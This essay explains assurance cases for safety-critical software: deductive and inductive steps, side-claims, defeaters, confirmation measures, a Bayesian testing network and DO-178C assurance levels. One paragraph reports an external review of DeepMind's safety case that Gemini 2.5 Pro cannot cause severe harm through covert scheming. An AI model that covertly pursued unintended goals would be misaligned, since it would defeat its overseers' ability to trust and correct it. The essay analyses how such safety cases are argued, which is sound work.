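Both formulas are false exactly when the side-claim and all the subclaims are true and the claim is false, so a side-claim is logically just another subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby draw it in a different place and colour because it has a different purpose. The ordinary subclaims usually describe the system, while the side-claim gives the conditions under which they are enough to establish the claim.

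For an argument over hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want a side-claim that the analysts have identified all the hazards and that the decomposition covers them all, individually and in combination. This deals with missed hazards and dangerous combinations, but not with mitigations that are too weak or use in unexpected surroundings. The side-claim therefore makes the step deductive only if the subclaims also state how small each risk is and the claims name the environment.

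### From "passed N tests" to a claim about reliability

Bloomfield and Rushby develop one example through several versions. It resembles some arguments for nuclear systems, where engineers need to know the probability that a system will fail when called on to act. The engineers run random tests that imitate real demands and infer the system's reliability from the results.

In the first version, a test report directly supports a claim, held with a certain confidence, that the probability of failure has a certain value. The analyst relies on a well-known statistical theory, but the argument gives no reason to think the theory's assumptions hold. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the problem to the analyst extracting facts from the report and interpreting them in a single step.

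In the second version, the report supports only the claim that the system passed N tests. A substitution step leads from this claim to the claim about reliability, with a side-claim that the statistical model is valid and that the analyst has applied it correctly. The modelling assumptions are now a claim that needs its own evidence.

The claim "passed N tests" is weak because an unreliable system can also pass N tests if nobody counts its failures. For example, a system that fails on every tenth demand will pass 4,603 tests in about 5,100 attempts. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore change the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

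The claim needs both halves. If a system fails each demand independently with probability q, the probability of N successes in N demands is (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 1/1,000 and N = 4,603, this is 1%. Testers who see 4,603 successes and no failures can therefore be 99% confident that q is below 1/1,000, in the statistical sense that a system with a q of 1/1,000 or more would pass every test at most 1% of the time. But if they ran a million tests and reported only the longest run of successes, the result would not support that confidence. A system with q = 1/1,000 would fail about a thousand of those tests and still produce about ten failure-free runs of at least 4,603. The words "no other failures" exclude this kind of selection.

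The step can be deductive because its conclusion includes the confidence level. If the conclusion were simply that the system is reliable, the step would not be deductive, because an unreliable system could pass every test by luck. When Bloomfield and Rushby examine the side-claim, they realise that this confidence accounts only for chance in the test results, not for the possibility that someone did the tests badly. They therefore relabel it.

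A reviewer may then ask how we know the tests were done properly. In reply, the analyst adds a second branch to the argument, with subclaims that the test procedure is sound, that the testers examined the actual software, and that the oracle (the means of judging whether each outcome is correct) is sound. An oracle that overlooks half of all failures would make a system look about twice as reliable as it is. This branch also needs a side-claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the testing.

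In the most ambitious version, experts express their doubts about the testing as probability distributions, and the analyst combines these with the test results in one model. This raises new doubts about whether the experts' figures are valid and whether they would give the same figures again. To make the step deductive, the analyst would have to claim that there are no further doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, aren't sure of that, so in their own worked example they leave the step inductive and add an unsupported claim labelled "other doubts".

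A sharp reviewer could have asked all of these questions about an ordinary inductive argument. The method adds a separate place for each answer, where someone has to support it. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the example to explain the method, so it can't show whether the method would lead engineers to ask more of these questions.

### Marking what is still missing

"Other doubts" is an example of a placeholder. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that steps will often be inductive while a system is in development, and suggest that software tools add the side-claim "something missing here" to such steps. The step is then deductive in form, since the placeholder stands for whatever the step needs. But no evidence supports the placeholder, so its presence shows that the work is unfinished. To find out which gaps matter most, engineers can give each placeholder a deliberately low confidence, such as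 1%, and calculate the effect on the top claim.

Clarissa/ASCE, the tool for the method, offers two other ways to record a doubt. The author can put a triangle on a step to mark it as inductive, though the tool attaches no meaning to the triangle. The author can also attach a defeater, a specific objection such as "this list of hazards leaves out maintenance work". A defeater is more useful than the triangle or the placeholder because it describes the problem, so engineers can investigate the objection and either refute it or repair the argument.

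If the objection is right, the author has to add the missing premise. A decomposition can take it as another subclaim. Most other steps allow only one subclaim, so the author has to insert a new step below or above the existing argument. Suppose the author argues from tests that a pump's software is reliable, and a reviewer points out that the pump may contain a newer version. The author can keep the existing argument but weaken its conclusion to "the tested version is reliable", then add a step above it that combines this conclusion with the claim that the pump contains the tested version.

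Two features of the tool weaken these safeguards. An author may label an unsupported claim as an assumption, and Bloomfield and Rushby then count that branch of the argument as complete. A hurried author could do this with "all hazards have been identified", as in SCSC's illustration of GSN. The tool also treats a step as accepted unless a reviewer objects. Bloomfield and Rushby considered a checkbox for reviewers to confirm that they accept a step's justification, but decided to record only objections, because people can investigate an objection. As a result, a step that several experts have checked looks the same as one that nobody has read. This is a problem for Rushby, who defends deductive steps largely on the grounds that they make reviewers look harder.

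### Theories outside the argument

The justification for a step can be long, and much of it may have little to do with the particular system. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Michael Holloway, a researcher at NASA. A teenager called Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father asks for an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument has four subclaims: Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving, he has not been in an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual.

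To show that these four are enough, someone would have to examine accident statistics and the risk factors for young male drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby want specialists to do this separately, in what they call a *theory*. The argument about Tim would refer to the theory of young men's driving, and would need side-claims that the theory is credible and that it applies to him. Other theories might cover a method of testing or a type of software analysis. Once experts have approved a theory, reviewers of individual cases don't need to recheck its contents.

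Reusing theories across cases is a good answer to Rushby's worry that one-off cases have too few reviewers, because a theory that many cases use would attract many more. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) urges standards bodies to publish theories in place of guidelines. Under that approach, the committee behind DO-178C would have had to write down why the standard's 71 objectives are enough. But an error in a popular theory would affect every case that relies on it.

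It's less clear that theories can make the steps deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby treat reasoning steps as *a priori* premises, which people believe because they understand the justification, and claims that rest on evidence as *a posteriori*. This fits the timing example, where the justification is arithmetic, but not the example about Tim. Whether drivers like him have few accidents is a matter of observation, and some drivers who meet all four conditions will crash. A theory could at most establish an upper limit on how often such drivers crash. Unless the claim about Tim also concerns a rate, the step is still inductive, and the gap is now in the theory.

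### Checking steps by proof and by computer

For some decompositions, a proof can replace the written justification. Viger and colleagues, whom Bloomfield and Rushby mention as fellow supporters of deductive steps, formalised several types of decomposition in 2020 and proved the conditions under which each type is deductive. They consider formalising whole assurance cases unrealistic, because the results would be too complex to write and understand, so they turned the types into templates. They demonstrated the templates on new cases and on existing ones that needed correction. One of them, Marsha Chechik, is also on Rushby's list of writers who reject deductive steps, so the two groups are less separate than the list suggests.

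A simple decomposition shows what such a proof involves. Suppose the claim is that everything in a set X has the property P. The author splits X into parts X₁, …, Xₙ and, for each part, makes the subclaim that everything in it has P. The side-claim is that every member of X belongs to at least one part. By the side-claim, any member x of X belongs to some part Xᵢ, and by the subclaim for Xᵢ, x has P. So everything in X has P, whether or not the parts overlap.

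The proof works for any X and P, so reviewers who trust it only have to check the side-claim and the subclaims. Sometimes the side-claim is true by definition. If Hawkins and colleagues defined "commanded" precisely enough, every insulin infusion would be either commanded or not. But if X is the set of all hazards of a chemical plant, and the parts are the hazards on the analysts' list, logic can't show that the list is complete, because that depends on the plant.

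Computers can do some further checking. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes Bloomfield and Rushby, describes one method. For each claim, an engineer records which object has which property in which environment. One such claim is that the software of ArduCopter, an open-source drone, is fit for purpose in its intended environment. A plug-in then translates the whole case into a logic program, and a reasoning engine runs queries on it.

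Some of these questions concern contradictions, such as one claim that the software has no vulnerabilities and another that it has residual security risks. Bloomfield and Rushby had noticed that many assurance arguments use words inconsistently, so checking for contradictions is useful. Other questions concern omissions. One rule for ArduCopter required every type of assessment to be complete, and the engine flagged that the case included no claim that the security assessment was complete.

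People write the rules, so the engine can only find kinds of omissions that somebody has already thought of. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases in the avionics and nuclear industries, but not how many faults the method found or whether human reviewers would have missed them.

A more basic limitation is that the translation turns each step of the argument into a rule that the claim holds if its subclaims and side-claims do. The reviewer of a deductive step is supposed to judge whether that rule is true, but the engine applies it without checking. Suppose an engineer argued that a drone is safe because its casing is blue, and attached a photograph as evidence. The engine would confirm that the top claim follows, unless someone had written a rule about what a safety claim requires.

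### Natural language deductivism

Philosophers who study everyday arguments have long debated whether it makes sense to complete arguments in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby base their method on natural language deductivism, the practice of reading and judging ordinary-language arguments as attempts at deductively valid ones, with premises that are plausible but not necessarily certain. They attribute the name to the philosopher Trudy Govier, who they say meant it pejoratively, and adopt it "with pride". Leo Groarke, a defender of the view, proposed the name himself in *Johnson on the Metaphysics of Argument* (Groarke, 2002) to distinguish his position from formal logic.

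In *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation* (1987), Govier grants that deductivism is attractively simple, because it recognises only one kind of good argument and one standard for inferences. But most arguments in science and ordinary life aren't valid as stated, and a strict deductivist has to regard all of those as equally worthless. As the philosopher David Stove pointed out, the argument that the next flame will be hot would then be no better after observing a million hot flames than after ten.

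Most deductivists avoid this by supposing that the arguer left some premises unstated. Govier objects that the reconstructed argument may be clear and convincing but not the one the person gave. Reconstructions can also become absurdly long. In her chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises*, she tries to complete two simple inferences from a history of science without using trivial premises, and estimates that they need seven or more added premises.

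Groarke replies that a sensible reader adds whatever the arguer plausibly took for granted. If someone argues that a suspect is guilty because witnesses saw him commit the crime, the unstated premise is that the witnesses are telling the truth. The argument is stronger when there are more witnesses and when they are more reliable. Deductivists can therefore rank arguments by how plausible their premises are, and needn't treat every argument that falls short of proof as worthless.

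Groarke handles statistical arguments in the same way. *Logical Dialectics* (2002) discusses his example: 96% of adult Americans watch more than ten hours of television a week, and Davis is an adult American, so Davis does too. Groarke makes the argument valid by adding an unstated premise. This premise could be that Davis isn't among the other 4%. But without further information about Davis, it is 96% probable, so it is no more certain than the original conclusion was given the original premises.

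It can be hard to say which premise an arguer left out. Groarke thinks that "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted" contains the unstated premise that no politicians can be trusted. Shecaira (2018) finds that reading implausible. The speaker may have meant only that most politicians are untrustworthy.

David Botting later defended part of the deductivist position. In his view, anyone who sincerely offers premises as good reasons for a conclusion is committed to "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", and adding this premise makes the argument valid. If nine out of ten ravens are black and all we know about a bird is that it is a raven, then "if it is a raven, it is black" has a probability of 0.9, and so does the conclusion that it is black. Botting accepts that people may need inductive standards to decide whether the evidence supports the added premise, so his approach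 keeps the argument deductive without removing the inductive judgement.

These disputes are mostly about how to interpret other people's arguments. In *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, Godden (2005) holds that a deductive reconstruction is justified only if the arguer is aiming at the deductive standard, or ought to be. People who use Assurance 2.0 do aim at it, and they write their own premises, so nobody has to guess what they left unsaid. Govier's worry about unfaithful reconstructions therefore has little force against them. Rushby and his opponents disagree about whether everyone who writes an assurance case *ought* to aim at the deductive standard, so Godden's condition can't settle their dispute.

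### The triviality objection

Another of Govier's criticisms does apply to assurance cases. Take any premises p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and any conclusion c, and add one more premise:

- IF p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ, THEN c

The added premise, which logicians call the *associated conditional*, makes an argument deductively valid whatever its premises and conclusion are. It does this for the argument that the system is safe because all identified hazards have been mitigated, and also for Cassano and Maibaum's argument about flying pigs, so a rule that every step must be deductive doesn't exclude any bad arguments.

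Govier adds that the associated conditional is redundant because it restates the inference. Anyone who can judge the conditional could have judged the original argument directly. She also points out that if every argument has such an unstated premise, there are no fallacies, only arguments with bad premises.

Groarke accepts this consequence. Govier had offered the argument "Roses are red, violets are blue; therefore Ed loves Sue" as a counterexample to deductivism. Groarke replies that anyone who seriously puts it forward must believe that if roses are red and violets are blue, then Ed loves Sue. With that premise added, the argument is valid, and it is bad because almost nobody would accept the premise. His position is consistent, but it means that we can tell good arguments from bad ones only by assessing their premises.

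The conditional doesn't reduce the doubt either. Write *p* for all the premises together. The conditional is false only if *p* is true and *c* is false, so:

- P(the conditional is false) = P(p is true) × P(c is false, given p)

If the premises are certain and the step has a 3% chance of failing, a conditional premise linking them to the conclusion is also 3% doubtful. Adding more premises of this kind wouldn't help either. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts A, B and "if A and B, then Z", but won't conclude Z until Achilles adds the premise that if all three are true, Z is true. The tortoise then asks for another premise linking the longer list to Z, and so on forever. At some point a reviewer has to judge that the conclusion follows without adding another premise.

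A deductivist can reply that the associated conditional is a bad side-claim, and that a useful one must be specific, independently checkable and supported by evidence. In *Inference Claims*, Hitchcock (2017) holds that a conclusion follows only if an acceptable generalisation covers the argument and rules out having acceptable premises and an unacceptable conclusion. This helps to explain the difference, because there is such a generalisation about systems whose hazards are all known and under control, but none that connects flying pigs with safety. However, Hitchcock allows the generalisation to rule out that combination "with some modal qualification", so his principle doesn't require every good argument to be strictly deductive.

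The side-claims in the examples meet the deductivist's conditions to different degrees. "The pump contains the tested version of the software" meets all of them, since an engineer can compare the two versions without thinking about reliability. "The statistical model is valid and correctly applied" is too vague to check until the analyst spells out that the demands were independent, that they resembled real use and that the oracle caught every failure. "Something missing here" meets none of the conditions, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby accept it only as a temporary measure.

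These conditions are largely independent of deduction, since someone who accepts inductive steps could also require authors to give specific, supported reasons why a gap is small. But meeting the conditions while making the step deductive is much harder than doing either alone. Any author can make a step deductive by adding a trivial premise, or find specific, well-supported premises if the premises don't have to guarantee the claim. Rushby's three-hazard example had specific premises but failed because it ignored combinations of hazards. A reviewer could prove this by describing a situation in which all the premises were true and the conclusion false. Describing such a situation would not refute an inductive step, because its author has already admitted that such situations exist.

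### "All hazards have been identified"

The most important side-claim in many safety cases is that the analysts have identified all the hazards. This claim is specific enough that one overlooked hazard would refute it, but it is much harder to support. The evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, like Rushby's 2020 proposal, concerns the method and the team's diligence, and a diligent team with a good method can still miss a hazard. The gap seems only to have moved from the step between the hazards and safety to the step between the team's work and the completeness of its list.

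The details of Assurance 2.0 strengthen this objection. Assurance 2.0 normally applies evidence in two stages, first establishing a claim about what was measured and then using a substitution step to reach the claim that is needed. For example, engineers may have measured how thoroughly their tests exercised the code but need to claim that the program contains no unreachable code. This substitution can be deductive, because any code that ran during a test is reachable. In the hazard case, "a competent team followed the method" would have to imply "the list is complete". The step would need another side-claim, that the method never misses a hazard when competent people use it, and few engineers would believe that.

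Bloomfield and Rushby deal with this by weighing how strongly the measured claim supports the useful one, and they accept the useful claim if the support passes a threshold. This is sensible, but substitution is one of their reasoning steps, so they are treating at least some reasoning steps as matters of degree. The inductive part of the argument therefore extends one level higher than the rule about deductive steps implies.

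So writing the side-claim down does not remove the gap, but it does help investigators locate the error when something goes wrong. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one of its premises must be false. Suppose a plant explodes because of a hazard that nobody had listed. In the inductive version of the argument, it may still be true that the engineers dealt with every hazard on the list, and investigators could find nothing false in the case except its conclusion. In the deductive version, they can point to the false premise that the list was complete, and to the evidence that persuaded people to believe it. The inductive argument's associated conditional would also be false, but investigators would learn from it only that the inference had failed.

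The side-claim also gives people something to test before an accident. Suppose a company has two teams analyse the same plant separately. The first finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first also found. The second team therefore found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it found 60% of all the hazards, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about 4 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss hazards that are hard to find. A company could run the same test for an inductive argument, but nothing in the argument would prompt it to.

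In this example, the test would also show that the side-claim is probably false as worded. Such a claim is likely to be false for any large plant if "all hazards" is taken literally, and a deductive step with a false premise gives no support to its conclusion. The author would do better to claim only that the total risk from unlisted hazards is below some limit, and to add that limit to the risk in the conclusion, which keeps the step deductive.

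## Evidence as premises

A limit on the risk from unlisted hazards is a good premise only if somebody can support it, and at the bottom of an assurance case that support has to come from evidence. Evidence almost never proves a claim about a complicated system, but a deductive argument needs premises that people are willing to treat as true. Rushby therefore sets a threshold for the weight of evidence. Once people judge that the evidence for a claim meets it, they accept the claim as a "settled fact" and use it as a premise.

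Suppose a reactor's safety case needs the premise that a valve closes within two seconds. Engineers have timed the valve 50 times, and a separate laboratory has checked their equipment. If the reviewers find this evidence sufficient, the argument will state that "the valve closes within two seconds", without a "probably". The reviewers may still have some doubt about the valve, but that doubt plays no part in the reasoning that builds on the premise. With many such premises, this leads to the lottery and preface paradoxes, in which each claim is acceptable on its own but at least one is almost certainly false. Even with a single premise, reviewers need to know what they are comparing with the threshold for accepting it.

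### Probability and weight

Rushby sees two difficulties with the intuitive rule of accepting a claim C when its probability given the evidence E, written P(C | E), is high enough. Even experts find this probability hard to judge directly, and it depends on what they believed beforehand. If reviewers are already 98% sure that some software is correct, and it then passes a test that all software passes, they should still be 98% sure, so the claim would meet a 98% threshold even though the evidence contributed nothing.

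Reviewers can instead ask how well the evidence tells the claim from its negation, ¬C. Philosophers call numerical answers to this question confirmation measures. One of them comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War:

- Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

The case for this formula, as set out by Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, starts from two assumptions. The weight of the evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. The final probability of the claim should depend only on this weight and the initial probability. It follows that the weight must be a function of the ratio between the two probabilities of the evidence. Taking the logarithm makes weights add up, as they do on a pair of scales. If the odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p),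 Bayes' theorem becomes:

- log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before the evidence + weight of the evidence

Turing measured weight of evidence in base-10 logarithms and called a tenth of a unit a deciban. Good thought this was about the smallest weight people can perceive. In one of Good's examples, a die is either fair or loaded so that it gives a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans to the hypothesis that the die is loaded. Any other result is four fifths as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts 1 deciban.

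Rushby's calculations use a measure that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952. Write *a* for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and *b* for its probability if the claim is false. The measure divides the difference between them by their sum:

- KO(C, E) = (a − b) / (a + b)

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for irrelevant evidence. Evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false scores 0.5, and evidence that is nine times as probable scores 0.8. Good points out that this measure always increases with his own, so the two rank all evidence in the same order. Other measures can give a different order. The simplest, P(C | E) − P(C), gives the same score to a rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to certainty, which Good considers a reason to reject it.

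A threshold on weight alone would be a mistake, because evidence can have a high weight even when the claim it supports is probably false. Rushby shows this with an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack. The evidence is that the card is an ace, and the claim is that it is the ace of hearts. The evidence is certain if the claim is true and has a probability of 3/51 if it is false, so it is 17 times as probable if the claim is true. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is 0.89, which is high, but the claim is 75% likely to be false. If the author accepts the claim anyway, it follows deductively that the card is red, although an ace is no evidence for that.

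Rushby replies that "ace of hearts" is two claims, and that an assurance case should have evidence for both. This is sensible for cards, but it's less clear how to divide a claim such as "the software is correct" into all its parts. Reviewers can avoid the mistake more simply by requiring a high probability as well as a high weight. Rushby's view allows this, since he wants people to consider several quantities before they decide. He also says they need not put numbers on these quantities, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough grades such as low, medium and high.

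### The testing network

Rushby works through one example with numbers. The claim is that some software is correct, and the evidence is that it passed its tests. He uses a Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities and their dependencies. A computer program updates all the probabilities when someone enters a new piece of information. The developers derive both the software and the test oracle from a specification, so a mistake in the specification can affect the software and also the means of judging it. The network has these inputs:

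| Quantity | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The software is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| An assessor rates the specification as testable | 95% if the specification is correct, 20% if not |
| The oracle is correct, given a correct specification | 99% if the assessor rates it as testable, 70% if not |
| The oracle is correct, given an incorrect specification | 2% if the assessor rates it as testable, 1% if not |
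| Correct software passes the tests | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
| Incorrect software passes the tests | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

Rushby first calculates the results without knowing the assessor's rating, and then supposes that the developers start testing only if the rating is good:

| Result | Rating unknown | Rated as testable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct software passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
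| Incorrect software passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim measure | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| The software is correct if it passes | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| The software is correct if it fails | 59.21% | 36.33% |

In the first column the tests are weak evidence, because a third of incorrect software would pass them. The measure is (0.9853 − 0.3307) / (0.9853 + 0.3307), which Rushby gives as 0.49. Correct software is about three times as likely to pass as incorrect software, so a pass has a weight of about 5 decibans. A failure also means little, because the software is still more likely to be correct than not after one.

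The assessor doesn't examine the software, but a good rating makes the oracle more trustworthy and raises the weight of a pass to about 9 decibans. Rushby suggests that similar reasoning lies behind a DO-178C objective that developers ensure each low-level requirement can be verified. This is a good use for a confidence claim, which can make evidence weigh more, though it would not make a reasoning step valid.

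Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, notes that the rating barely changes the probability that the software is correct but greatly raises the confirmation measure. However, the doubt remaining after a pass falls from 0.51% to 0.15%, a reduction of more than two thirds. The change looks small partly because the software was already 98.5% likely to be correct before testing, so it would have met a 98% probability threshold without any tests.

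Rushby says that he "plucked from the air" the probabilities he put into the network, and that the network's value lies in trying out different assumptions. His results also don't match his printed inputs. With those inputs, incorrect software passes 13.70% of the time before the rating and 7.58% after it, and the measure rises from 0.76 to 0.86. To get his figures of 33.07% and 13.33%, a bad oracle would have to pass incorrect software about 86% of the time, rather than the 30% he prints.

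The rating gives the tests more weight in both versions, so Rushby's qualitative point holds. But if a regulator set the threshold at 0.7, the tests without the rating would fall short in one version and meet it in the other. The decision would then depend on one of 13 unmeasured numbers.

Two members of an outside review team applied confirmation theory to the evidence for Google DeepMind's argument that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the process made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". This is close to what Rushby expects. It also suggests that the threshold will usually be a matter of informed judgement, with no figure that reviewers could check.

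### Why not weigh the reasoning too?

If informed judgement can admit a doubtful claim to an argument, it isn't obvious why it can't admit a doubtful step. A premise that is 97% likely to be true may mislead the regulator about as much as a step whose conclusion is 97% likely to be true if its premises are. Under Rushby's scheme, the doubtful premise can be accepted if the threshold is suitable, but the doubtful step can't be accepted at all. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), which follows the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, treats the two doubts alike, making confidence in a conclusion depend on confidence in each premise and in the justification for the inference.

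Rushby raises this objection himself. He answers that reasoning steps are a matter for logic, and that methods for weighing evidence are insensitive to the content of those steps. He argues that weighing the whole case in effect removes the subclaims and attaches all the evidence directly to the top claim, which he calls flattening the argument. The result would be a collection of evidence like that collected under DO-178C, without the explicit reasoning that assurance cases were supposed to add.

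This is a fair criticism of some methods. Suppose a method gives each claim the product of the probabilities of the claims directly below it. If someone argues that a drone is safe because its casing is blue, and a photograph makes the colour 99% certain, the method will give a 99% probability that the drone is safe. It has no way to include the judgement that colour is irrelevant to safety.

Weighing doesn't have to work like that. Write *p* for all the premises of a step together and *c* for its conclusion. Then:

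- P(c) ≥ P(p) × P(c | p)

Judging P(c | p) requires thinking about what the step means. For the drone, it is just the probability that a drone is safe, whatever its colour. The subclaims stay in the argument, where reviewers can examine them one by one. Rushby's own network isn't flat either. Its calculation goes through the correctness of the specification, the oracle and the software, none of which anyone observes. The reason a testable specification leads to a better oracle isn't in the network, so an author would still have to write it down. That is a reason to keep the written argument, but people can also weigh its steps.

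The effort required is a better reason for not calculating everything. Rushby's network needs 13 probabilities for a single kind of evidence, and the number can grow quickly. A result that depends on two yes-or-no questions needs 4 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, model the effort of applying belief networks and two other methods. They note that earlier research identified the extra effort as a barrier to adoption. This effort also counts against using numerical methods for evidence. Rushby's response there is to let people judge the evidence informally, and they could judge reasoning steps the same way.

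Rushby also replies that authors can choose their subclaims but have much less choice about what they can observe. Engineers can directly observe few important properties of a system, so they have to combine several indirect observations and tolerate some doubt. This justifies trying harder to remove doubt from reasoning steps, but it doesn't justify refusing a step when the better subclaims turn out to have worse evidence.

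The different treatment also gives authors an incentive to present reasoning as evidence. An author could attach a hazard analysis directly to the claim that a plant is safe and call this an evidential step, leaving reviewers to decide only whether the analysis is weighty enough. Assurance 2.0 discourages this by having authors first state a claim about what was measured. But the boundary still depends partly on judgement. Rushby recommends weighing items of evidence together when they depend on each other, and giving them separate subclaims joined by a reasoning step when they are independent. He thinks that testing and formal verification (a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification) normally belong together, but that one could treat them as independent for software of extremely high quality.

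In their later work, Bloomfield and Rushby put numbers on reasoning steps themselves. They do this only after people have judged the argument to be sound, which would exclude the blue drone. Their basic calculations then give the top claim a confidence that depends only on the evidence and the assumptions, whatever the shape of the argument above them. Rushby had admitted in 2015 that a calculation of this kind resembles flattening, and defended it as a measure of strength for arguments that are already sound. To allow for better and worse justifications, Bloomfield and Rushby add a factor *f*:

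- confidence in the claim = f × confidence in (side-claim AND subclaim)

They intend this factor for steps that people have accepted as deductive. But if reviewers were certain that the side-claim and subclaim implied the claim, they would have to consider the claim at least as probable as the two together, so *f* could not be less than 1. If they set *f* at 0.97, they must have at least a 3% doubt that the claim is true when both of the others are. An engineer who accepts inductive steps would call this doubt a gap.

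### Fewer objectives for less critical software

Many standards demand less assurance when a failure would do less harm. DO-178C does this in four levels, which Rushby summarises:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives to meet with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous or severe-major | 69 | 21 |
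| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

"With independence" means that people other than the developers do the checking. It seems reasonable to put less effort into software that can do less harm, but this graduated assurance is awkward for anyone who thinks every assurance argument should be sound. If the Level A argument needs all its parts, it's hard to see how a Level D argument can be sound without most of them.

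Rushby rejects deleting a subclaim as a way of weakening an argument. If the argument about the 10-millisecond response time loses its premise about handing over data, the system could be late even if the remaining premises are true. Deleting a premise from a deductive step always has this effect unless the premise was redundant.

He accepts lowering the threshold for evidence. Suppose engineers must measure the handover time at Level A but may rely on the manufacturer's data sheet at Level C. The premise is less certain at Level C, but the premises still imply the conclusion. An author can even remove a whole item of evidence in this way. If the developers skip the testability rating, the tests provide weaker support for the same claim. A shorter list of objectives therefore doesn't prove that a premise has been removed.

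The conclusion is equally probable whether the author deletes a premise or lowers its evidence threshold. In the example of the data bus in the sealed unit, the doubt is the same whether the author states the premise and cites the data sheet or omits the premise and leaves the data sheet uncited. There is also no natural point at which the threshold becomes too low. Rushby treats a premise with only trivial evidence as equivalent to a deleted one, but the step above it is still deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case can stay sound while people become less confident in it, so they want a measure of confidence in addition to soundness.

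Keeping the premise has one practical advantage, though it is mostly a matter of bookkeeping. A standards committee can write a single argument for every level and set a different threshold for each claim at each level. If a manufacturer later wants to use Level C software for a Level A function, its engineers can see which evidence they have to strengthen. If the premise had been deleted, they would first have to work out what was missing.

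Real changes between levels can be hard to classify. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. At Level B, they need only make each decision come out both true and false. Suppose a program should act only if A and B are both true, but it ignores B. Two tests, one with both true and one with only A false, satisfy the Level B rule without revealing the fault. Rushby counts the weaker rule as a lower threshold for evidence. But if the argument contains a claim about what the tests covered, Level B weakens both that claim and the step from it to the conclusion that the software is correct. Rushby disapproves of weakening a case in that way, so whether the change is acceptable depends on where the case's author draws the boundary between evidence and reasoning.

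The largest drop, from 62 objectives to 26, comes between Levels C and D, and thresholds don't explain all of it. Michael Holloway's reconstruction of the argument behind DO-178C suggests that the argument itself also changes. At Level C, developers show that the code meets detailed low-level requirements and that these meet the high-level requirements. At Level D, they go directly from the high-level requirements to the code. Rushby accepts this as another valid way to weaken a case. Even if the parts the two levels share have the same thresholds and every step is deductive, he considers the Level C argument clearly stronger. He concludes that an argument's strength depends on more than valid steps and evidential thresholds, and suggests that it may lie in the ability to withstand challenges.

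Bloomfield and Rushby use their factor *f* to represent this difference, because people are less confident of one long step than of two short ones. So a reviewer may accept both arguments as deductive but trust the reasoning in one more. Rushby expects the difference to disappear if someone formally verifies the code against the high-level requirements, since the proof would make the long step as trustworthy as the short ones.

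## How doubt adds up through an argument

An assurance case for a large plant may rest on hundreds of premises that reviewers have accepted despite some doubt. If the steps are deductive, probability theory sets an upper limit on the doubt that these premises can leave in the conclusion.

### The sum of the doubts

Let the doubt in a claim be one minus its probability, and suppose that premises p₁, p₂, …, pₙ deductively imply c. Whenever c is false, at least one premise must be false too. The probability that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. Therefore:

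- doubt(c) ≤ doubt(p₁) + doubt(p₂) + … + doubt(pₙ)

Rushby takes this result from the philosopher Ernest Adams, who studied how probability passes from premises to conclusions. With 25 premises at 99% each, the doubts add up to 25%, so the conclusion is at least 75% probable. This bound holds even if the premises aren't independent. If one faulty test rig would make all 25 false, and nothing else could make any of them false, there is a 99% probability that all are true, well above the 75% minimum.

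If the premises are independent, the probability that they are all true is the product of their probabilities:

- P(all premises true) = P(p₁) × P(p₂) × … × P(pₙ)

For 25 premises at 99% each, multiplying the probabilities gives about 78%, while adding up the doubts and subtracting them from 100% gives 75%. The results are close because the sum double-counts only cases where more than one premise is false, and these are rare. The difference grows as the doubts grow. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that five subclaims and a side-claim at 90% each give 53% by the product and 40% by the sum.

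Premises in a real case are often not independent. For example, two subclaims about keeping programs apart, one in time and one in memory, may both rely on the same operating system. Bloomfield and Rushby still defend multiplying the probabilities. They argue that every claim in a sound case has to be true, so people judge each subclaim assuming the others are true. If people do this, the product is exact, because P(p₁ and p₂) = P(p₁) × P(p₂, given p₁). But two teams that each assess one subclaim in isolation have not made that assumption.

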